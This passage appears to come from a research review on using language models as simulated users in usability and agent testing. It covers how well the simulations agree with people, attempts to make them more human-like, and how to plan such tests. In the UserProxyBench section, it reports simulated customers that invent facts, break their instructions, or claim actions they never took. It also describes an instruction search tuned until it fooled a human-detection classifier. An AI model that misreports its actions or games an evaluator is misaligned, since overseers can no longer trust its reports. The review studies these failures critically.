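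The ratings also weren't based on feelings, because Sun and colleagues had each twin infer them from its persona and a record of its actions. In the τ-bench and PRISM-X studies, models that rated people's own sessions still made large errors, so differences between the conversations can't explain all of the disagreement. But people who read the same transcripts might also misjudge the user's feelings. Adding human readers to the comparison would show whether the errors come from the model or from information missing in the transcript.

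Some simulated feedback has no basis in the session. In *What Would GPT Click*, GPT-4.1 produced complaints about loading speed, although the page was a still image. When a task mentioned making plans for a family, some answers described an ordinary web page as "family-friendly".

Researchers have tested personas more often than any other possible cause of the mismatch. Details such as personality and experience of the topic did not significantly change the simulated first clicks, and personas did not improve exact predictions of shoppers' next actions. Profiles helped more in *SimulatorArena*, but they came from the conversations that the model had to reproduce. These experiments show that the details researchers usually collect add little to predictions of what people choose. Other details might help, such as the width of a shopper's desk when she is choosing a monitor.

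The last cause is the simplified page. The twins in the Rufus study chose wedding outfits from text alone. Adding pictures doesn't solve the problem by itself, since GPT-4.1 received the real screenshots in the first-click tests and still often misjudged where people would click. Those tests had no text-only version, so we can't tell whether the screenshots helped. Running the same simulated users with and without images would be an easy way to find out.

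### Performance and satisfaction among people

A simulated user that performed exactly like people might still give different ratings, because performance and satisfaction are only loosely linked in people. In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in an experiment and a selection of published papers, and recommended measuring all three. An earlier review by Nielsen and Levy found a closer link. In about three-quarters of 57 studies, users preferred the system they performed better with.

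Hornbæk and Law (2007) collected raw data from 73 studies for *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. They scored every measure so that higher was better, so a positive correlation means that good results on one measure tend to accompany good results on the other.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 | ± 0.059 |
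| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 | ± 0.064 |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 | ± 0.062 |

The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction is 0.164, so each predicts less than 3% of the variation in the other (0.164² ≈ 0.027). The link is still fairly consistent, since 86% of the studies that measured both found a positive correlation. In studies that recorded preferences, people made errors about 13% of the time with the system they preferred and 18% with the other.

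Hornbæk and Law also compared how well people thought they had performed with their measured performance. The correlation averaged 0.22 for accuracy (six studies) and 0.30 for speed (five studies), and neither average was clearly different from zero. Hornbæk and Law call these correlations negligible, which is too strong. Both averages are higher than the 0.164 above, but they are much less certain because they come from so few studies.

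Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found stronger links in data from 90 ordinary usability tests with more than 2,000 users. Most of the tasks had a definite end, such as filing an expense report. The timing of the question mattered a great deal:

| Correlation of satisfaction with | Asked after each task | Asked once, after the whole test |
|---|---|---|
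| Task completion | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Time taken | −0.47 | −0.25 |
| Number of errors | −0.44 | −0.16 |

A person who has just failed a task will probably rate it poorly, but their rating of the whole test also reflects everything else that happened in it. Averaging also affects how closely completion and satisfaction correlate. Sauro and Lewis found an average correlation of 0.41 among people doing the same task, and 0.68 when they compared the averages of different tasks.

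Even at the higher figure of 0.51, completion predicts only about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction. In the Rufus study it could predict none, because every shopper completed both tasks but their satisfaction varied widely. A simulated user could still match people on both measures, but researchers would need to check each one separately.

### Predicting satisfaction from the log

Developers of spoken dialogue systems tried to get round this problem in the 1990s by calculating satisfaction from the session. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a method for systems that people talk to, and later tests covered systems for email, voice dialling and train times. People use the system and fill in a satisfaction survey. A regression then finds the weights that best predict their answers:

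predicted satisfaction = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, corrected for chance. Each *c* is a cost of the dialogue, such as the number of turns, the time taken or the number of inappropriate replies. N puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The sizes of α and the weights *w* then show which measures matter most. A developer can use them to estimate satisfaction for new sessions without another survey.

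PARADISE predicted ratings with some success, including for systems other than the one used to set its weights. But *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that it could not distinguish between groups of users. Two people with identical logs get the same predicted satisfaction, even if one is pleased and the other is angry. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) notes that researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

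Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, applied PARADISE to a modern assistant. Programmers asked GitHub Copilot whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from an American health privacy law. From 32 conversations and 21 possible predictors, the regression kept three:

| Predictor | Weight |
|---|---|
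| Average words per reply | −0.583 |
| Turns that supply information | −0.485 |
| Turns in which the assistant takes the initiative | +0.422 |

The average reply had 129 words, with a standard deviation of 105. A conversation with replies of about 235 words would therefore have a predicted satisfaction 0.583 standard deviations below average, or about 2 points on scores that ranged from 20 to 37. The second predictor had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of turns, which makes it almost a measure of conversation length, so a structural measure did help to predict satisfaction here.

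Task success was not on the final list. People can't be dissatisfied with errors they haven't noticed, and participants mostly agreed with the assistant's assessments (3.3 out of 4), even though these often differed from the experts'. For a requirement about creating passwords, for example, the assistant cited code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed.

The last version of the model that included task success explained 42% of the variation in satisfaction, so the final version leaves well over half unexplained. Even this fit is probably overstated. The full model explained 73% of the variation using 21 predictors and 32 conversations, but 21 predictors made of random numbers would be expected to explain 68% (21/31). The weights of the three remaining predictors are therefore quite uncertain, as is the exclusion of task success.

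A language model that rates a transcript has more information than PARADISE because it can read the words. But both are limited, since much of what makes one user happier than another never appears in the log.

### Exceptions to the rule

The Rufus study allows a direct test of the rule, because it has counts and ratings from the same sessions. To compare measures with different units, divide each gap between people and twins by the typical spread of the two groups:

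gap = difference between averages / √((SD of people² + SD of twins²) / 2)

For turns, this gives 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16 standard deviations. The same calculation for the other published averages gives:

| Measure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Turns | 0.16 |
| Times the user typed something | 0.54 |
| Recommended products clicked | 0.60 |
| **Satisfaction with the product** | **0.69** |
| Related questions clicked | 0.86 |
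| Characters in all messages | 1.01 |
| Clicks of any kind | 1.33 |
| Words in the first message | 1.89 |

The gap between simulated and human users on satisfaction is mid-range among the gaps for the session counts. The gaps for trust, helpfulness and enjoyment ratings are smaller. Sun and colleagues report p-values above 0.1 for these three ratings, which with 80 sessions per group implies gaps below roughly 0.26 standard deviations. The number of turns is the only count in the table with a gap that small.

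Two features of the study make the ratings look better than the counts. The twins' personas drew on the participants' own feedback, and different programs recorded the clicks of people and twins, which may have widened the difference in click counts. But the number of words in a first message hardly depends on the recording program, and that measure shows the largest difference between people and twins.

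Other studies have exceptions in both directions. An agent's success rate can be counted from the session, yet it was up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people. Prompted models also rarely predicted when a shopper would leave without buying. In the other direction, simulated users in PRISM-X reproduced people's overall ranking of four chatbots almost perfectly, although preferences are subjective. In *What Would GPT Click*, click tasks matched people better than multiple-choice and rating questions when comparing the most popular answer, which was the same in 71% of the click tasks and 50% of the questions. They matched worse when comparing the whole distribution, which differed significantly in 53% of the click tasks and 45% of the questions.

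Whether a measure is structural or affective is therefore a poor predictor of whether simulated users will match human participants on it. Still, task completion and turn counts often match.

### Does the instruction matter more than the measure?

Alternatively, agreement may depend on how far the instruction, rather than the user's own state, determines the outcome. This would explain why simulated users match people on filling a cart, which the instruction asks for, but not on choosing a jacket, which depends on taste, or deciding to leave a shop, which depends on patience. The first-click tests offer some support. People converged on one area of the page mainly when the task's wording contained part of that area's label, and this was also one of the few situations in which the simulated clicks would have led to the same conclusion as the human ones.

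The PRISM-X ranking seems to contradict this, since no instruction told people which chatbot to prefer. But the chatbots were the same for everyone, and that is another shared influence. Suppose that a share *s* of the variation in ratings comes from the task and the system, and the rest from the individual user. A simulated user that reproduces the shared part perfectly and knows nothing about the individual can reach these correlations with people's ratings at best:

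single sessions: √s

averages over *n* users: √(s / (s + (1 − s)/n))

If *s* is 25%, the limit is 0.50 for single sessions but 0.93 for averages over 20 users, because averaging cancels out most individual differences. This would explain how the twins could predict the group's ranking correctly while getting most individual favourites wrong.

After seeing a match, researchers can easily conclude that the instruction determined the outcome, so they need to measure the instruction's effect separately. They could measure how much people given the same instruction differ from one another. By that standard, the Rufus instructions did not determine the number of turns, which varied a lot among people. The hypothesis then predicts that average turn counts may agree, but that a shopper who takes many turns won't reliably have a twin that does the same. Researchers could test this with the existing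 data. Customers with a real need also bring more of their own circumstances to a session than participants playing a role, so agreement with them may be lower.

A direct test would randomly assign people and simulated users to one of two shopping tasks with the same assistant. The tight version would ask for the cheapest 27-inch 4K monitor from a fixed list. The open version would ask them to look for something for their desk and to buy it with their own money only if they wanted it, with the same pay for taking part either way. The two explanations make different predictions:

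| | Tight instruction | Open instruction |
|---|---|---|
| If the type of measure matters | Turns and purchases match, but products and satisfaction don't | The same |
| If the instruction matters | Turns, purchases and products match | Purchases and products don't match, and turns match less well |

Testing satisfaction requires another experimental condition, because instructions can't determine how a person feels. Half of each group could use an assistant that keeps recommending products outside the budget. This would annoy nearly everyone, so the hypothesis predicts that simulated users will match the drop in average satisfaction from the other assistant to this one, but won't show which people mind most.

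The experiment is feasible. If the number of turns varies as much as it did with Rufus, a little over 100 sessions per group would give an 80% chance of showing that two averages agree to within half a turn. Detecting a difference between purchase rates of 60% and 80% would take about 80 sessions per group. Some participants would also have to repeat their task later to provide a human baseline.

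## Attempts to make simulated users behave more like people

Developers have tried to make simulated users behave more like people by rewriting prompts, supplying more data about real individuals, training models on human conversations, and using software to search for better instructions. The largest improvements have been in how simulated users sound. A few methods have also brought their decisions or survey answers closer to people's. But researchers have hardly tested whether any of these methods makes simulated users' ratings of satisfaction with an assistant or trust in it more accurate.

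### Telling the model to act differently

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to stop behaving in ways that people don't. In one rerun of τ-bench, Seshadri and colleagues made the simulated customer less polite by allowing GPT-4o only one or two polite phrases per conversation. In a separate run, they gave it a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The last two columns show the change in calibration error, so a negative number is an improvement.

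| Group | Agent's success with people | Original error (points) | Less politeness | Local name and city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 | +2.4 | not tested |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 | −4.9 | not tested |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Making the simulated customers less polite improved the match with human participants for three groups, but greater realism may not be the reason. The agent's success rate with the simulated customers also fell, from 50.0% to 46.7%, which moved it closer to the rates for AAVE speakers and the three countries and further from the rate for speakers of Standard American English. Some of the changes may also be noise from re-sorting the tasks into difficulty levels.

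The results for names and cities are even harder to interpret. For India, calibration error fell by 7.9 points, but the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the Indian participants' rate of 46.2%.

Zhou and colleagues based the prompt that made GPT-5-mini less polite on their own findings about how people differ from simulated customers. Besides worsening the calibration error, it lowered the model's User-Sim Index from 70.9 to 64.6. Some features moved towards the human level and others away from it:

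| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the customer's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns that switch strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Two of the index's six scores account for most of the drop. The error-reaction score fell from 73.6 to 50.1, which lowered the index by 23.5 / 6 = 3.9 points, and the higher calibration error lowered it by another 1.8. But the error-reaction score depends on rare events. Emotional turns became only 0.6 percentage points rarer, and that alone cut their Dice score from 100 to 70. The index therefore probably exaggerates how much less human the customer became. The worse calibration is more serious, although the test covered only 50 tasks.

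### Impatience and other traits set by hand

A prompt can also make the customer difficult. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer support in online shopping, varied the customer's mood, patience and clarity on 20 tasks where these traits were likely to matter. Qwen-Max played the customer and GPT-4o was the agent.

| Simulated customer | Success on one attempt | Success on all of three attempts |
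|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient and clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry, patient and clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm, impatient and clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm, patient and vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry, impatient and vague | 40.0% | 10% |

Vagueness and impatience hurt the agent more than anger did, though with 20 tasks the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He et al.) reports a similar effect, which *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites as evidence that small changes in user behaviour can greatly change success rates.

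Tests using simulated users with chosen personality traits are useful stress tests, but they don't show how an agent will perform with its actual customers. *AgentWorld* (2026), for example, lets a team generate hundreds of users whose agreeableness averages 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows whether a company's customers average 0.2, or whether real disagreeable people write like the simulated ones.

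An added trait can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. For example, making a simulated shopper impatient should make it give up sooner, but should not change which jackets it prefers. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines this problem in simulated users of recommendation systems and warns that average satisfaction scores can hide it. A trait may also change only how a model talks and not what it does. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests for this by giving a model a long profile, followed by an everyday errand that never mentions the trait, and checking whether the trait still governs what the model does.

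### Interviews and surveys

Researchers can base simulated users on what real people say about themselves instead of inventing traits. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, a personality test and economic games, and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant using different amounts of this material.

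The main test covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, with the answers to the target questions withheld. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the possible gain over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, used for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
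| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

An accuracy of 72.8% can therefore be reported as "92% as accurate as people themselves", which sounds better than it is, because giving everyone the same answer already reaches 75% on that scale. The 85% that Hullman and colleagues cite for twins built from interviews is on the same scale and comes from an earlier version of this study, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. On the stricter measure in the last column, demographics add almost nothing about the individual, while the interview and survey together capture about two-thirds of what can be predicted.

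Richer data also made the simulated answers more varied, closing 57% of the gap in spread between simulations based on demographics and people. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions raised accuracy to 75.2%. The trained model reached 62.2% when given only demographics, so most of the gain depended on the personal data.

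But interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what people did with real money. In the economic games, which included the Trust Game, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games. Relying on an AI system is also a decision with consequences, so predicting people's opinions better may not help predict their reliance. Nobody in the study used a product. A team that can get two hours with each customer could test the product with them instead, though it could reuse the interviews for later tests.

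### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Prompted models are still assistants playing a part. Developers train an assistant to predict its own next message from the conversation so far. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models called UserLMs to predict the user's message instead:

assistant training: maximise P(assistant's reply | conversation so far)

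user training: maximise P(user's message | user's goal, conversation so far)

The training data came from 343,951 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each user's goal. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one for predicting that the user leaves. Starting from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, worked better than starting from a model already trained as an assistant.

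| | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the goal description | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | not measured |
| Probability of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 38.9% | 94.0% | not measured |

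The improvement in ending conversations matters most for usability tests, because prompted models so rarely give up or leave.

Naous and colleagues then had each model, acting as the user, bring 65 maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. They present the lower score as more realistic, but they had no people do the tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to what human users would get. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added its own requirements, such as forbidding Python's built-in min and max functions. Real users also leave things out and change their minds, but a simulated user that omits part of its task will lower the score even if people would have included it.

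On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. Although it was playing the customer, it sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame weak instruction following, which is plausible given how the model was trained. Naous and colleagues used deliberately vague goal descriptions so that it would learn to fill in the details, but a τ-bench customer has exact order numbers and a list of fallback options, and any invented detail can ruin the session. They also started from a base model, which lacks the training that teaches assistants to follow long instructions. These choices make the messages more natural but can make the model worse at a prescribed task.

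### Copying what people mean

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found another weakness of imitating messages. Models trained to copy people's wording in comments, reviews, emails and chat messages picked up their tone but often took the opposite side. A language model judge scored how well each response matched the main points of the real one. The models trained to copy wording averaged 6.5 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model.

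HumanLM instead learns to describe a user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. It generates these descriptions from a post and a user profile, then uses them to write its response. In training, a judge compares the descriptions with what the person actually wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards the closest matches. This raised the average score to 13.2, which is still very low in absolute terms.

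In a live test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and compared their answer with responses from three models. HumanLM's response was the most similar for 41.4% of them, compared with the roughly 33% expected if the three models were equally good. Its similarity ratings were also significantly higher than the other two models', so the method seems to help, but only modestly.

The version trained on opinions nevertheless came last of 31 models on τ-bench. It had learned to write single comments about strangers' family quarrels, which is poor preparation for a long customer-service chat, so the result may be due more to the training data than to the method.

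*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 8,040 real customer-service chats from a mobile app to train a simulated customer, to try to reproduce whether the real customer left contact details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first scored how interested the customer seemed at each turn, and the simulated customer learned to produce both the score and the message. Further training, in conversations with an assistant, rewarded it for ending at the same level of interest as the real customer and for following a similar path of scores. If a real customer's scores were 2, 3, 3, 4 and the simulated customer's were 2, 3, 4, the reward treated the paths as the same apart from a small penalty for length.

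Of the real customers in the test set, 51.2% left their details. With prompted general-purpose models, the share ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, and the best F1 score for predicting who would do so was 68.2%. Predicting that everyone would leave their details scores about 67.8%:

F1 = 2 × 0.512 × 1 / (0.512 + 1) ≈ 0.678

TRACER beat the strongest alternative by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 80% or higher. This is the clearest case so far of training that improved a simulated user's decisions as well as its style. But the test used the same app and assistant that real customers had used, so a team with a new product would lack the training data and have no assurance that the model would transfer.

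### Evolving the instructions

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* keeps the ordinary model and searches automatically for better instructions. The task stays the same, and only the description of how the customer communicates changes. The search works like this:

1. A program asks a language model to propose several customers for a task. It starts with four possible behaviours (terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity) and switches each on or off for each customer.
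2. A second request turns each proposal into detailed instructions, which the program adds to the simulated customer's prompt.
3. Each customer has a full conversation with the agent.
4. The system reduces the customer's messages to 19 numbers, such as words per turn and the share of turns with pushback.
5. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations estimates how likely the customer is to be human. A coverage score measures how well the whole group of customers spreads over the range of human behaviour.
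6. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and writes a critique. Another edits the program's code, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

The score that decides which programs survive is

fitness = w × human-likeness + (1 − w) × coverage

Without coverage, the search could keep producing the same convincing character. The best programs contained concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. Their characters included a distracted commuter and a forgetful older person. A search that started with only polite and patient behaviours produced about as much human-like variety, so the difficult customers were not just a product of the starting list.

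Sixteen annotators then read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the evolved simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated customers. The advantage over the standard version is clear, but the match with real people is less certain. If the conversations were split evenly among the three types of customer, each percentage could be off by about 15 points.

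A good impression can miss much of what the other scores measure. The first three rows are scored from 0 to 1, and the last two are Dice scores out of 100.

| | Standard customer | Evolved customer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: classifier's probability of being human | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Retail: coverage of human behaviour | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| WildChat: classifier's probability of being human | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
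| WildChat: similarity in giving information | 62.9 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
| WildChat: similarity in asking for clarification | 36.7 | 35.2 | 86.0 |

On WildChat, the evolved users fooled the classifier almost completely but became slightly less like people in how they gave information and asked for clarification. The search had optimised against that classifier, so fooling it is weak evidence that the simulated users resemble people.

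A better test is whether simulated users help to build an agent that works for people. The study tested two agents in live chats with people. The agent trained partly on conversations with evolved customers succeeded more often than the one trained only on conversations with standard customers (36.4% against 29.5%) and took unwanted actions less often (10.2% against 18.6%). A simple comparison of the 239 chats can't rule out chance for either difference, but in an analysis that accounts for the tasks, the first agent's estimated odds of success were about twice as high.

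### How MirrorBench scores likeness

Testing whether a simulated user sounds human takes more care than a single classifier allows. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with the real users in 795 conversations from four public datasets. A language model summarises what each real user wanted, and the simulated user pursues that goal. The assistant is given the original conversation, which keeps the new one on a similar course. The comparison covers only the users' messages.

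Three scores come from a language model acting as judge:

- similarity: how closely the simulated user's style and behaviour resemble the real user's, from 0 to 1
- indistinguishability: how often the judge picks the simulated user as the more human of the two, where 50% means it can't tell them apart
- realism: whether the simulated user seems human according to a written list of criteria, without a real user for comparison

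The other three measure vocabulary. One, for instance, takes the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words and averages the shares. MirrorBench then compares each result with the real users':

z = (simulated user's value − human average) / human standard deviation

A *z* of 0 matches the average person, and a simulated user can miss it by being either too varied or too repetitive. The judge also compares conversations with themselves as a control, which shows how far its scores are from those identical pairs should get.

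With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 itself got the highest similarity scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were closest to people in vocabulary. However, GPT-4o's similarity score on one dataset ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and the highest score came from GPT-4o itself. Claude's similarity scores still correlated with those of human experts at 0.61 to 0.70.

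Different tests can give opposite results for the same model. On one dataset, Claude picked GPT-4o over the real user in about half of the comparisons, so it couldn't tell them apart. But the AI detector that Naous and colleagues used gave GPT-4o's messages a 3% chance of being human. The two tests used different prompts and datasets, and they also relied on different clues.

MirrorBench also measures sounding human separately from acting like the particular user. When Claude played users asking for information and received only a short topic instead of a full description of the goal, its indistinguishability score rose from 62% to 84%, but its similarity to the real user fell from 0.213 to 0.189. With fewer instructions, it wrote messages that were more natural but further from what the person had wanted.

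### Why a convincing user can still give wrong ratings

A transcript test covers only the interactor role. Suppose two simulated users write the same messages, but one rates the assistant 2 out of 5 and the other rates it 5 out of 5. Readers of the transcripts will find them equally human, but at most one rating can match that of the person being simulated. Researchers also need to check whether simulated ratings rise and fall when people's ratings do, for example after the assistant makes a mistake.

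The τ-bench comparison allows a partial check, because Zhou and colleagues scored models separately on style and on agreement with people's ratings of the same sessions. Among the models in their main results, Claude 3 Haiku agreed best with people's ratings (78.3 out of 100) but matched human style worst (22.1). Training a model to write like a user evidently doesn't teach it to rate sessions as people do. Three of the four models trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 61.6 and 67.4 on ratings, while the general-purpose models scored 72 to 78.

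Simulating trust presents the same problem. A model can learn to write "are you sure?" as often as a suspicious customer does without becoming less likely to accept the answer.

HumanLM and TRACER are meant to represent what users feel or intend, but they learn this from labels or scores that another language model infers from the text. Both may therefore represent a customer who types "ok thanks" and closes the chat in annoyance as satisfied. Training on users' actual satisfaction would require many conversations in which people also reported how they felt. Zhou and colleagues have such sessions but kept them out of training because a model trained on them could not be fairly tested on them.

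## Using simulated users early in development

Even the best-trained simulated users are unproven as judges of satisfaction and trust, but a team can use them to answer other questions early in development. They are most dependable for findings that a developer can confirm without knowing whether a person would have behaved the same way. For example, if a simulated customer presses "Pay" and gets an error, a developer can reproduce the error by pressing the button. A successful payment is weaker evidence, because it shows that paying is possible but not that people will find the button.

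### What a team can learn before recruiting anyone

Early in development, the clearest use for simulated users is finding broken flows. *AI Agents for Web Testing* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents WebProber, a prototype that takes a web address, explores the site as a user might, and reports bugs and usability problems.

Simulated users report some usability problems that aren't real, but a second model can filter out many of these false reports. In *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, Touir, Ktata and Soui had a supervising model check whether the simulated user had acted in line with its persona, whether the button or field it complained about existed at that step, and whether it was still pursuing its task. On 45 prototype interfaces, these checks raised precision from 0.75 to 0.91 for problems covered by an ISO standard, reducing false reports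 from one in four to about one in eleven, with little change in recall. Experts decided which problems were real, so the figures don't measure how many would trouble users.

A rehearsal with simulated users also tests the study itself. If they interpret a task in two different ways, its wording probably needs work. But people can still misread instructions that models interpret correctly, as some did in τ-bench.

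Simulated users make faulty logging easy to find because they keep their own record of every action. If their records show 200 products added to carts and the website's log shows only 140, the log is missing 60 events. This check works even if the simulated users don't behave much like people.

Simulated users can also identify a version that is much worse than the others, as they did with the weakest writing assistant in SimulatorArena. A 3-point advantage in success rate of one version over another is unreliable, because Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates varied by 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

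Measuring satisfaction and trust requires human participants. So does measuring adoption, because simulated shoppers rarely leave without buying. Measuring effects on a particular group requires participants from that group, as the dialect gap in τ-bench showed.

Holter and colleagues, who tried UXCascade with eight UX professionals, similarly want simulated sessions to complement human studies early on, so that teams can save participants for the questions where they matter most. Blink UX's *Real Users vs. Synthetic* (2026) accepts simulated users for trying out interview guides and early concepts but opposes replacing people with them. Blink UX is a consultancy with a commercial interest in human research, so its acceptance of these uses is stronger evidence than its opposition to replacement.

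### How UX researchers judged UXAgent

Sixteen UX researchers evaluated UXAgent as a way of piloting a study. They praised the innovation but worried about how simulated users would be used in their field in the future. In an evaluation that collected ratings and comments, five researchers each spent about 40 minutes with the 60 "buy a jacket" sessions, looking for ways to improve the study.

On five-point scales, they rated the ability to interview a simulated user 4.8, the final outcomes and statistics 4.6, and the record of actions 4.2. They rated the data 3.6 for trustworthiness, with wide disagreement, and 3.0 for realism. The interviews, which they rated highest, are also the hardest to trust, because a model can explain any choice fluently and nobody compared its explanations with a human shopper's.

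The rehearsal with simulated users led one researcher to notice that the study counted actions without recording what kind they were. Discovering this after 60 sessions with people would have been expensive. Another researcher thought the speed of simulation would encourage teams to revise their designs more often.

Some of the researchers drew false conclusions from the data. One began comparing the shopping habits of personas called Jake, although the system had assigned the names at random. Another sorted one column of a spreadsheet without the others, which scrambled the rows.

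Most of the five also noticed that non-binary personas bought less. One suspected that the shop had too few unisex jackets, and found a session in which a non-binary persona searched for one, opened a women's jacket and left without buying. One session can't prove this hypothesis, though the developers regard it as proof. The low purchase rate could also come from how the model simulates non-binary shoppers. The researcher could settle part of the question by counting the shop's unisex jackets.

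The researchers objected that the model might reproduce stereotypes about how much women and men buy, and that biases from its training might distort the design of the real study. They also found the records of its reasoning tedious to read and too detailed to be realistic. The developers also warn that some researchers may be tempted to skip the test with people.

These are opinions from people who had used the tool once. A stronger test would be to have some teams pilot their studies with simulated users and others without them, then count the faults that appear when real participants take part.

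### Planning a test of one assistant

Suppose a railway company has an assistant that helps passengers claim compensation for delays. Version A asks for the booking number, the train and the length of the delay, one at a time. Version B asks for the booking number, looks up the rest and asks the passenger to confirm it. The company and its results are invented.

The team first writes down how it will decide whether to replace A with B. It will switch if passengers file more claims correctly with B and their average satisfaction falls by no more than 0.3 points out of 5.

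It also sets limits on how far simulated results can differ from people's before it stops using them as forecasts. The limits are one message for session length and 10 percentage points for correct claims. Like the margin in an equivalence test, these limits serve their purpose only if they are chosen before seeing the results.

Next, the team picks three models from different developers to play the passengers. It writes 20 tasks, including some where the delay is too short for compensation and the right outcome is a refusal. Each model does every task ten times with each version, for a total of 1,200 sessions. If B files more claims correctly with all three models, the team then tests with people. If the better version differs between models, the team reads the transcripts to find out why.

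### Checking that simulated users follow their instructions

A simulated passenger that ignores its instructions can spoil the comparison without a visible error. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how often simulated customers ignore their instructions. They used 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven models in turn as the customer and GPT-5.5 always as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task from the customer's instructions, and another model reviewed them. Claude then graded the sessions without knowing which model had played the customer.

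Three faults matter most for the railway test:

- Leaked information: the customer volunteers details it should give only when asked. One simulated customer in UserProxyBench opened with its name and phone number. A passenger who does this saves version A from asking its extra questions, so A and B look more alike than they are.
- Invented facts: the customer reports something that isn't in its instructions or didn't happen. One claimed to be turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did. A passenger who turns a 35-minute delay into 70 minutes may get compensation that the task was meant to refuse.
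- Early stopping: the customer leaves before reaching its goal. A passenger might thank the assistant for promising to look into the claim and end the chat before submitting it.

The agent's success rate is a poor way to find these faults, since 24.4% of successful sessions contained at least one broken instruction. Leaks were the most common fault (480 cases), and the agent's success rate was only 4 points lower on average when they occurred. But in successful sessions with a leak, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it had done less of the work the task was supposed to test. Departures from the goal, which include early stopping, were rarer (134 cases) but were associated with a success rate about 52 points lower.

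| Simulated customer | Sessions with every instruction followed | Agent's success rate | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | $0.014 |

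The most expensive model did not follow instructions the most closely. At these prices, running 400 sessions each with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost the railway team about $103, not counting the assistant's side of the conversation.

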